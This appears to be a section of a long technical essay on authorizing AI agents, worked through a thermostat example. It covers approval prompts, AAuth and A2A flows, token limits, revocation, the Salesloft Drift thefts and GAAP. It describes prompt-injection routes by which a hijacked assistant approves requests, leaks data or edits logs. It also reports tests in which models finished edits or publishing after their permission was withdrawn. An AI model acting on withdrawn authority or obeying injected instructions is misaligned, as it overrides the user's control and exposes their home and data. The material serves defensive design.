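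There is better evidence that people get tired of prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users had Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them may have been watching it work instead of approving each action. Watching is reasonable for a programmer at a desk, but not for someone whose assistant deals with the supplier's agent at 3 a.m.

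Login prompts come closer to measuring *e*. Many companies have employees confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phones, and an attacker with a stolen password can trigger the same prompt. Prompts triggered by an attacker are always harmful, so the share that employees approve is *e*. In 2022, Microsoft put it at about 1% for the first prompt. However, the attacker can keep trying, and if each prompt had an independent 1% chance of approval, at least one of 50 would be approved about 40% of the time. In September 2022, an intruder got into Uber this way after a contractor rejected repeated login requests and then accepted one.

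The 1% figure probably doesn't apply to access requests. Someone who isn't logging in knows that a login prompt is wrong, but a request about heating that names the user's own electricity supplier is quite plausible.

Older research is mixed on whether users pay attention to permission requests and warnings. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. But *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users ignored only about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, and a tenth of Firefox's. They ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. Users evidently don't click through everything, and a warning's type and design matter a lot.

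*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for AI agents. About 200 people in the US trained an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about what data it could share, and a question could cover several pieces of data. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that this could happen.

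Participants had also picked out the data they thought the assistant would need. They agreed to share data 78.2% of the time when they had wrongly judged it necessary, and about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. In the thermostat example, asking would score about −3.6 at the first rate and 0.4 at the second, on either side of the break-even point. So a question may be worth asking only if the user understands what the task requires.

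Sharing an unneeded detail in a survey differs from letting in a fraudster, and the participants had nothing of their own at stake. But Wu and colleagues had asked them about privacy beforehand to make them more careful, so ordinary users might do worse.

The participants also refused too often. In 46.3% of cases, they withheld a social security number that the task required. If users wrongly refused good requests that often in the thermostat example, asking would score only 0.16, even with *e* at 0.2.

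### Predicting the user's answer

Wu and colleagues propose software that learns to predict a user's answers so that it can ask less often. Their predictor gives a language model the user's age range, education, gender, attitudes to privacy and AI, and earlier decisions. It adds the likely answers of users who have made similar decisions, a method shops use to recommend products.

The predictor matched the participants' own decisions 85.1% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time. With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than approving everything. With decisions from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

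Overall, the predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants wanted to keep private. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the 26% of requests it was most confident about, but the user would still have to answer the rest. The test also left out every decision where a participant had chosen to be asked again next time, and those were probably harder to predict.

A bigger problem is that the predictor learns what users do rather than what is good for them. Nearly all the participants overshared at least once, so a predictor that copied their habits perfectly would overshare too. An attacker could also exploit the learning. If the supplier's agent made 20 harmless requests and the user approved them all, the predictor might treat the twenty-first, for the list of empty hours, as more of the same. Wu and colleagues sensibly keep the predictor out of the language model's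 reach, but that wouldn't stop an agent from building up a record of approved requests. They didn't test the predictor against an agent that was trying to fool it.

A wrong refusal usually does less damage than a wrong approval, so an assistant could use predictions mainly to refuse. If the predictor gives a high probability that the user would say no, the assistant can refuse without asking and add the request to the weekly list. When a yes is highly probable, the assistant could approve without asking if the user can easily undo the action and has agreed in advance to such approvals.

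For some households, a standing rule would work as well as asking the user. In the smart-home part of the study, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. The only device was a lighting control, though, and people may be more careful about heating.

### Getting the question to the right person

The requesting agent has to wait while the assistant asks the user. A2A has a task state for this, called "authorization required". According to AGNTCY, an agent puts a task in this state when a step exceeds the agent's authority, and the client (the agent that sent the task) then has to get the authorization. If the client is working for another agent, it can put its own task in the same state, and the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person.

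This works well when the user is at the top of the chain. Suppose the user tells the assistant to arrange cheaper heating. The assistant gives the job to the supplier's agent, which passes part of it to the heating firm's agent. That agent pauses because it needs to know when the house is empty. The supplier's agent then pauses too, and the assistant sees that its task is waiting and asks the user.

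When the supplier's agent makes the first contact, it is the client and is responsible for getting authorization. However, the people above it in the chain work for the supplier and can't give permission for somebody else's thermostat. The assistant can use the state to make the supplier's agent wait, but it has to ask its own user separately.

A2A doesn't define what the user's answer covers. Under its specification, entering the state doesn't authorize anything, and a credential that an agent obtains this way doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. If the user approves 20 degrees for tonight, the agent can't treat that as approval for tomorrow unless the assistant's developer, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension has defined it that way.

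AGNTCY has its own approval step, which stops a call to a tool and sends the user's registered device a notification naming the caller, the receiving agent and the tool. It suggests connecting this step to A2A's state, so that the user sees both the job they delegated and the specific action an agent is now requesting. Seeing both would help, because "Change the thermostat's lower limit" is hard to judge without knowing that the job was to save money on heating. But only the action can go into the permission, because software can't check a later request against a general aim.

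A question can also lose information as agents relay it. A sample reply in MuleSoft's documentation for its A2A software reads: "To continue this task, additional authorization is required." The reply also contains technical details for the client's software, but if an agent passed only that sentence to the user, the user would not know what they were approving. Xu and colleagues found that agents often lose a user's limits when they restate a task, and they could garble a question just as easily. Agents should therefore pass along the original request with the question, as structured data.

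### AAuth's person server

AAuth, the proposal that gives every agent its own key, handles the user's decisions in one place. A person server keeps track of which agents act for a person, asks that person for approval and records the answers. If the user's assistant and the supplier's agent both supported AAuth, the thermostat request could go like this:

1. The supplier's agent gets a person token from the person server. It identifies the user to the assistant but grants no permission by itself.
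2. The agent presents the token to the assistant and asks for control of the thermostat.
3. The assistant replies with a signed statement of what the agent asked for and on whose behalf.
4. The agent takes the statement to the person server, which shows the request to the user.
5. If the user agrees, the person server issues a token for that access, and the agent presents it to the assistant.

The assistant signs the statement in step 3, so the agent can't request one thing from the assistant and get the user's approval for another.

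The weak point in this arrangement is that the assistant accepts approval from whichever server issued the person token, and the supplier could run its own. Hardt requires the party being asked for access to apply its own policy as well. A household's policy should include accepting approvals only from the person server its user chose. AAuth also ties each agent to exactly one person, so the supplier would need a separate agent for every customer.

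AAuth can reduce the number of questions through missions. A mission is a plain-language description of a job, which the agent proposes and the user can edit before approving. For instance, the supplier's agent might propose to "keep heating costs down from 11 to 17 January, between 16 and 21 degrees". The person server checks each request against the mission and everything the agent has done under it. It shouldn't ask again about access the user has already approved.

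A mission can include a list of approved tools, but AAuth doesn't enforce the list, because an agent uses its tools on its own machine, where nobody else can see. Hardt describes it as a record of what the person agreed to. If the supplier's agent used an unlisted tool, the user might find out afterwards from the log, provided the agent reported it. So the household still needs an enforcement point in front of the thermostat.

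An agent can also widen a mission in small steps. The supplier's agent might start with the thermostat range, then ask for 15 degrees on weekday mornings, then for the times when people usually leave, and finally for the full list of empty hours. A user who would have refused all of this on the first day might still approve each step. Hardt recommends showing the original mission and every accepted change alongside each new request. That would help within a single mission, but Hardt acknowledges that an agent can also widen its access through a series of separate missions. The assistant should therefore show everything the agent is already allowed to do under any mission.

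A little evidence suggests that people want something like this. *AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet*, by the operators of a small group of agents, compares their system with an August 2026 draft of AAuth. The operators had independently developed a way to approve proposals that resembles missions, and they were doing by hand what a person server would do. But they were still planning how to adopt AAuth, so their account doesn't show how well it works in practice.

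### Letting the user question the agent

AAuth also has a clarification chat, in which the user can reply to a request with a question. If the user asks "Why do you need to know when we're out?", the person server passes the question to the supplier's agent. The agent can answer, send a narrower request or withdraw. An honest agent might realize that it can manage without the list and ask only for the thermostat, which would be better for the user than either approving or refusing the original request.

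The chat also gives a dishonest agent a chance to argue. Current language models write persuasively, and a fraudster's agent would have a good answer ready. AAuth requires a limit on the number of rounds and recommends five, which seems like more than a request involving a thermostat would need. It also requires the person server to mark the agent's answers as the agent's own claims. The user should use the chat to narrow a request rather than to judge whether the agent is honest.

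### Who writes the prompt

In most apps, the company that wants access explains why it wants it. That is a conflict of interest. As Hardt writes, "The agent chooses the words and gains from being believed." AAuth requires the person server to show the agent's explanation separately from the description given by the party that controls the data or device. When both describe the same access, the person server can't decide on the agent's words alone.

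In a household, the assistant supplies the second description. Its language model shouldn't write it in its own words either, because the model has read the agent's message and may repeat its phrasing or follow an instruction hidden in it. Ordinary software can instead fill in a fixed template from the form that the enforcement point will check, so the user approves exactly what the software will enforce.

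Here is a bad prompt for the electricity example:

> Your energy partner needs access to keep your home comfortable and your bills low. Continue?
>
> [Yes, always] [Yes] [Not now]

The prompt doesn't name the supplier or say what the agent would get access to. The benefits come from the agent's sales pitch, but they look like the assistant's own advice. "Yes, always" has no end date, and participants in the study by Wu and colleagues picked a similar option, "always share", for about a third of their decisions. "Not now" suggests that the assistant will keep asking.

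A better one would look like this:

> An agent you haven't used before wants to control your heating.
>
> **Who it is:** your electricity supplier. Its web domain matches the one where you pay your bill.
>
> **What you would allow:** setting the thermostat between 16 and 21 degrees until 17 January.
>
> **What it can't do:** read your calendar or join your home network. It asked for both, and the assistant refused.
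>
> **What the agent says (not checked):** "We heat your house when power is cheap."
>
> If you don't answer by 8 p.m. tomorrow, the answer is no.
>
> [Refuse] [Allow until 17 January]

The line about the calendar is useful even though the assistant has already refused. An agent that requests access to the calendar and the home network to adjust the heating is asking for too much, and the user may want to take that into account. The prompt also states that the job requires neither, which matters because participants shared much more when they misjudged what a task needed.

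A longer prompt takes longer to read, so it only makes sense if the assistant asks rarely. Anthropic found in 2025 that restricting Claude Code to specified folders and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Similarly, a household could set an allowed thermostat range once and have the assistant ask only about requests outside it.

### Where the user answers

A link in the supplier's message is a bad place to ask for approval, because an attacker could start their own request and send the user a link to approve it. AAuth's first defence is to show the full request on the approval page, so that the user can recognize one they didn't start. A stronger defence is for the person server to contact the user through a channel the user set up beforehand, such as the server's own app, so that no outside link is involved.

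The assistant must not be able to use that channel itself. If the person server sent approval links by email, an assistant that manages the user's inbox could open the link and approve the request, perhaps because the supplier's agent had told it to. Requiring a fingerprint or a passcode on the user's phone prevents this.

Microsoft changed its login prompts after attacks like the one on Uber. Since May 2023, people who approve a login in its Authenticator app have had to type in a number shown on the login screen. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve it by reflex. A household could use a similar check, as OpenClaw does with its pairing codes. The supplier would show a short code in the customer's online account, and the user would type it into the assistant's prompt. An impostor who triggered the prompt couldn't put a code in the user's real account.

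### Batching, and what happens when nobody answers

The assistant can save several questions and ask them together at one time of day. AAuth lets the person server decide whether to combine questions or ask them one at a time. In the thermostat example, asking five questions together might cut the cost of interruption from $0.50 to $0.10 each, which raises each question's score by 0.40. But if the longer list makes the user approve just four percentage points more of the harmful requests, that cancels the gain. So each request in a batch should have its own answer, without an "approve all" button. It makes sense to show all of one agent's requests together, because several harmless-looking requests can add up to a harmful one.

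Time of day matters too. If waking the user costs $5 instead of $0.50, asking about the thermostat scores −2.30, so refusing is better. The assistant can hold the question until breakfast and leave the heating as it is.

If the user never answers, the assistant should treat that as a refusal, even if the agent set a deadline. Anything else would reward an agent for asking when the user is asleep or on a plane. The user will sometimes miss a night of cheap power, but that costs far less than a burst pipe.

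AAuth lets an agent start again after a request has timed out, which could lead to the kind of repeated prompting that worked at Uber. The assistant therefore needs its own limit, such as asking once about each type of access and then waiting until the user reopens the matter. The limit should apply to the supplier's whole domain, since the supplier can create as many agents as it likes. A fraudster with many domains could get around that, so the assistant should only interrupt the user about companies they already deal with and put requests from any others on the weekly list of refusals.

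Keeping a request open while the user decides can also reveal information about the user. An AAuth server can report the request's status as "interacting" once the user has opened the approval page. It uses different error codes for a user who refused, one who opened the page and gave up, and one who never responded. These details are useful to an agent that works for the user, but a stranger's agent could learn from them that nobody has responded for three days. That is another reason to refuse an unfamiliar agent at once and ask the user later. If the user says yes, the agent can get access the next time it asks.

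## Limiting, monitoring and withdrawing access after it is granted

Suppose the user lets the supplier's agent control the thermostat from 11 to 17 January, but only between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. and only within 16 to 21 degrees. The agent may not pass the permission on. An authorization server can write all these limits into an access token, though each still leaves the agent some discretion.

| Limit | How the token expresses it | What the agent could still do |
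|---|---|---|
| Thermostat only | The device's name in the list of permitted resources | Infer from its readings when people are out |
| 16 to 21 degrees | A lowest and a highest value | Heat an empty house to 21 all day |
| 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. | A field that the household's server defines | Choose 16 degrees at 10:59 p.m. for the whole night |
| 11 to 17 January | Standard fields for start and expiry | Leave behind a schedule that still runs on the 18th |
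| No passing on | The fingerprint of the agent's key | Send another company's commands as its own |

OAuth has no standard field for a temperature range or daily hours, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets each service define its own fields, which the household's enforcement point can check. The enforcement point should also return the thermostat to the household's schedule at 11 p.m. and when the permission ends. Otherwise the agent's last setting would stay in force after the agent lost access.

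### A permission that ends with the task

A week is only a guess at how long the job will take. If the agent only needs to learn how quickly the house warms up, and it finishes on Wednesday, it keeps control of the heating until Sunday for no reason. AGNTCY therefore calls for permissions that end when the task does.

A2A gives each task an ID but doesn't define a credential tied to that ID. In AGNTCY's proposal, the credential would name the task, the agent, the permitted actions and the devices they apply to. It would limit delegation, expire quickly and work only for an agent that proves it holds the right key. It would also have to specify whether one approval covers a second use within the same task, which A2A doesn't specify.

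Because the assistant receives the task, under A2A it also records the task's status and can close it, so the supplier's agent couldn't prolong its permission by never reporting that it had finished. But some jobs, such as keeping heating costs down, have no natural end, so permissions for them still need an expiry date.

### Giving access without giving the secret

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues states that a language model must not have access to its agent's credentials or to those its tools need, since a prompt injection could get the model to reveal them. The draft also advises against fixed API keys for agents because they tend to stay valid for a long time, although A2A accepts such keys.

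The simplest way to follow this rule is for the household's software to carry out the action, as it did when the supplier's agent asked for 20 degrees. The agent then never holds a credential for the thermostat, so an attacker who hacks the supplier can reach the thermostat only through the household's checks.

Some services offer only a password page, where a broker can log in for an agent. In October 2026, the password manager company 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, which does this for people's own assistants (1Password, 2026). When an agent reaches a login page, it identifies itself to 1Password with a digital key. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and approves or refuses on their own device. 1Password then fills in the password without showing it to the agent. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal,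 2026) lists Muse and Grok Bot as agents the product will connect to, with others such as Claude Duet expected later.

1Password's security page for an earlier integration with Claude explains how such a login works. 1Password fills in a password only on a website that matches the one saved with it, so a lookalike domain doesn't receive the password. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form, and if the login fails, 1Password clears the password before Claude starts reading again. 1Password also removes its buttons from any browser tab that Claude controls, so Claude can't click them to reach another login. Each approval covers one session, and 1Password deletes its temporary copy of the login within nine hours.

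The same page lists the risks that 1Password accepts. An attacker who controls the user's computer can get around the protections, and the website receives the password, as it does in any login. The most important risk for a gatekeeper is that 1Password doesn't control what the agent does after signing in. An agent signed in to the thermostat manufacturer's website could ignore the 16-to-21 range and might be able to add another user to the account. The nine-hour limit doesn't prevent this, because the website controls how long the agent stays signed in.

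This kind of broker therefore suits an assistant the user already trusts with the whole account, but it is a poor way to admit the supplier's agent. Even a trusted assistant can read a malicious web page while signed in. In *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) warned about agents that act on untrusted content with their user's permissions. In response, 1Password let users turn off automatic sign-in to its own web app.

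### When the approval changes before the action

At 5 p.m. an agent checks that it may set the heating to 20 degrees and schedules the change for 6 p.m. At 5:30 p.m. the user finds a broken window and withdraws the permission. The heating will still come on at 6 p.m. unless something checks the permission again at that time.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security flaws in how Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw handled approvals, all since fixed. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if somebody had rewritten it since the approval. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval prompt had left out. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 flaws, so the collection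 shows how approvals can fail but not how often they fail across products.

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether models notice such changes. In 18 tasks, an agent read an approval, prepared an edit to a record and then made it. Its instructions allowed the edit only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. In some runs the agent got no signal, while in others it got either a notice about the change or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often each model finished the job without valid permission.

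| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of its runs. The first column overstates how careless the models were, since in 22 of the 36 cases nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9 times.

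Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. A notice can also come too late. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final command together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

The service that makes the change therefore has to check the permission itself, in the same operation as the change. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet had to fix software bugs and then publish the result, but their approval to publish was silently withdrawn before they reached that step. They published in all 12 runs without a check on the approval and in none of the 12 runs with one, since the check blocks publishing without approval. After the refusal, they published in 11 runs to a test server that their instructions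 had named as a separately approved alternative, and in the remaining run they stopped.

An ordinary benchmark can miss cases where an agent acts after losing permission. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the customer could withdraw to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents. When models changed an account after losing permission, they still got full marks because the official scoring is based only on the final state of the database.

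A check also has to confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose the user approves 21 degrees for the old boiler, approves it again for a new boiler, and later withdraws the second approval. Software that checks separately whether some approval is still in force and whether some approval fits the current boiler would wrongly allow the setting, because the first approval is still in force and the second fits the new boiler. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, enforces the single-approval requirement.

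### A reservation that works once

A single check is harder to arrange when one service keeps the user's approvals and another controls the thermostat. The thermostat's service can ask whether the approval still holds, but the user might withdraw it between the answer and the command. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation:

1. The approval service confirms that the permission is still valid.
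2. It issues a reservation for one exact action, such as setting this thermostat to 20 degrees now, with a unique number and an expiry time.
3. The thermostat's service checks the reservation, makes the change and records the number as used, all in one operation.
4. If anyone presents the same reservation again, the service refuses it.

The user can still withdraw the permission after step 2, and the reservation stays valid until it expires. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the change happens at most

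τ + 2ε

seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 1.2 seconds.

A very short reservation can expire before anyone uses it. When a single program on a desktop computer ran 16 requests at a time, almost none finished within a tenth of a second, but about 99% finished within one second if they concerned different records. A thermostat that gets a few commands a day could easily use one-second reservations.

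An approval should depend only on facts that matter to the decision. In one of the tests, an approval applied to an exact version of a record, so a change to a field the model had never read was enough to cancel it. Similarly, if a heating permission depended on everything the thermostat reports, a low battery could end it. The permission should instead depend on facts such as which boiler is installed and whether the household still buys electricity from this supplier.

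### What should reopen a decision

Checking a permission when it is used shows whether it has been withdrawn, but someone first has to notice a reason to withdraw it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services send one another security alerts, and the OpenID Foundation has a standard for this called the Shared Signals Framework. An alert might report that someone seems to be reusing a stolen token or that an account has become riskier. The receiving service should then reduce or end the access, or rerun its policy check. A household would get these alerts only if the supplier sent them, so the assistant also needs its own warning signals.

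| Signal | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The supplier reports a break-in or a stolen key | Suspend all its access and ask the user before restoring it |
| The same signed request arrives twice | Reject the copy, and suspend access if it happens again |
| The agent keeps asking for temperatures outside the range | Refuse, and tell the user after a few attempts |
| The agent moves to a new domain | Treat it as a stranger and repeat the first checks |
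| The user changes electricity supplier | End the permission |

Ordinary software can detect all of these and suspend access without using the assistant's model. Suspending the heating permission by mistake does little harm, because the thermostat returns to the household's schedule.

Kasselman and colleagues also require a log that shows any tampering. It must record at least which agent asked, for whom it was acting, the action and resource it requested, the policy decision and when it was made, any risk that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal with its cause. In a household, the assistant's model should have no way to edit this log, because a hijacked assistant would have a reason to do so.

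A short credential lifetime forces repeated checks even if nobody notices a problem. For example, the user's permission might last a week while the agent's token lasts an hour. The agent then has to renew the token many times, and the authorization server can repeat its checks each time. Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. If the user withdraws permission at a random moment, a one-hour token keeps working for half an hour on average and an hour at most.

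That delay matters where the service checks only the token, as a thermostat manufacturer's server might. An enforcement point that checks every command against the user's current rules can stop the agent at its next command, even if the token hasn't expired. AGNTCY's access policies already work this way. With very short token lifetimes, however, an hour's outage at the authorization server would lock out an honest agent, which is tolerable if the household's own heating schedule takes over.

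### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, intruders used Drift, a trusted AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to take data from hundreds of companies. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that an intruder got into its GitHub account and downloaded code between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took Drift customers' tokens. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that the intruder used the tokens against Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, and that over 700 organizations were potentially affected.

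Each customer had approved Drift before the August attack, so Salesforce received valid tokens for an approved application, and the attack didn't require any customer to make a mistake at the time. Similarly, a thief who took a supplier's tokens could reach every household that had approved the supplier's agent. Tying each token to a key would help only if the supplier kept the key somewhere the thief couldn't use it.

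*UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the thieves also took refresh tokens. A refresh token lets an application get new access tokens without asking the user again, so limiting an access token to an hour gives little protection if the thief can keep renewing it. The permission behind both tokens needs its own end date. If the heating permission ended on 17 January, a thief who took the supplier's tokens in March would get nothing from this household.

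After a break-in at a supplier, an assistant should suspend all of the supplier's access, not just the part named in the first alert, because early reports are often too narrow. Google's first report on the Salesloft Drift data theft, on 26 August, dealt with Salesforce. Two days later, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) added in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

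Salesloft revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce, which stopped further theft through them but couldn't recover the data already taken. Google's researchers explain in ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* that the intruder had exported large volumes of data, mainly to look for more credentials. Paganini mentions keys for Amazon's cloud service and tokens for the data company Snowflake. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that such keys might open other systems and told affected companies to replace them. A leaked record of when a home is empty is harder to remedy than a leaked key, which a company can replace in an afternoon, because people can't easily change when they go to work.

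### Keeping track of what has been shared

After withdrawing an agent's access, the user needs to know what data the agent already has. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that keeps a record of this. GAAP runs an assistant's plan step by step and labels each piece of private data, along with anything derived from it. Before a step sends labelled data to an outside party, GAAP checks whether the user has already decided if that party may have that item. If not, it asks the user and normally saves the answer.

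GAAP also logs every disclosure, with the item, the recipient, the time and the exact content. It uses this log to track disclosed data that may return in something the recipient sends back. Suppose the assistant gives the supplier the empty hours on Monday and downloads a heating report from it on Thursday. The user then asks the assistant to forward the report to a plumber. GAAP finds Monday's disclosure in the log, labels the report as possibly containing the empty hours and asks the user whether the plumber may have them. Without the log, the user would have to read the report closely to notice whether it contained them.

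In tests with seven prompt-injection attacks on 20 tasks, GAAP let no private data out without permission. Each of the seven attacks worked against an unprotected agent on at least some tasks. Five attacks still sometimes worked when a second model judged each step, and five sometimes worked against Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the rules.

This protection made the agent slower and more expensive. On two standard benchmarks, GAAP took 188 seconds per task on average instead of 28 and cost about 51 cents instead of 18. It also lowered task success by up to 10% and asked the user 1.5 questions per task, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Saved answers had already reduced that from 3.8, but 80 of the 100 tasks in the test were variations on the other 20. A household with more varied requests would probably have to answer more questions, and approval fatigue would then weaken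 a system that depends on the user's answers.

Users can revoke GAAP's saved permissions, but the permissions have no end date, so a one-week permission would need an extra rule. GAAP protects only the confidentiality of data. It would stop a hijacked assistant from sending out the calendar but not from setting the thermostat to 12 degrees.

The log covers only what the assistant sends through GAAP. It wouldn't include the family's holiday dates if the user typed them into the supplier's website, and it doesn't show whether the supplier has told the heating firm the hours when the house is empty. GAAP can still give the user an exact list of what the assistant sent and when. The user can ask the supplier to delete those items, but can't check whether it did.
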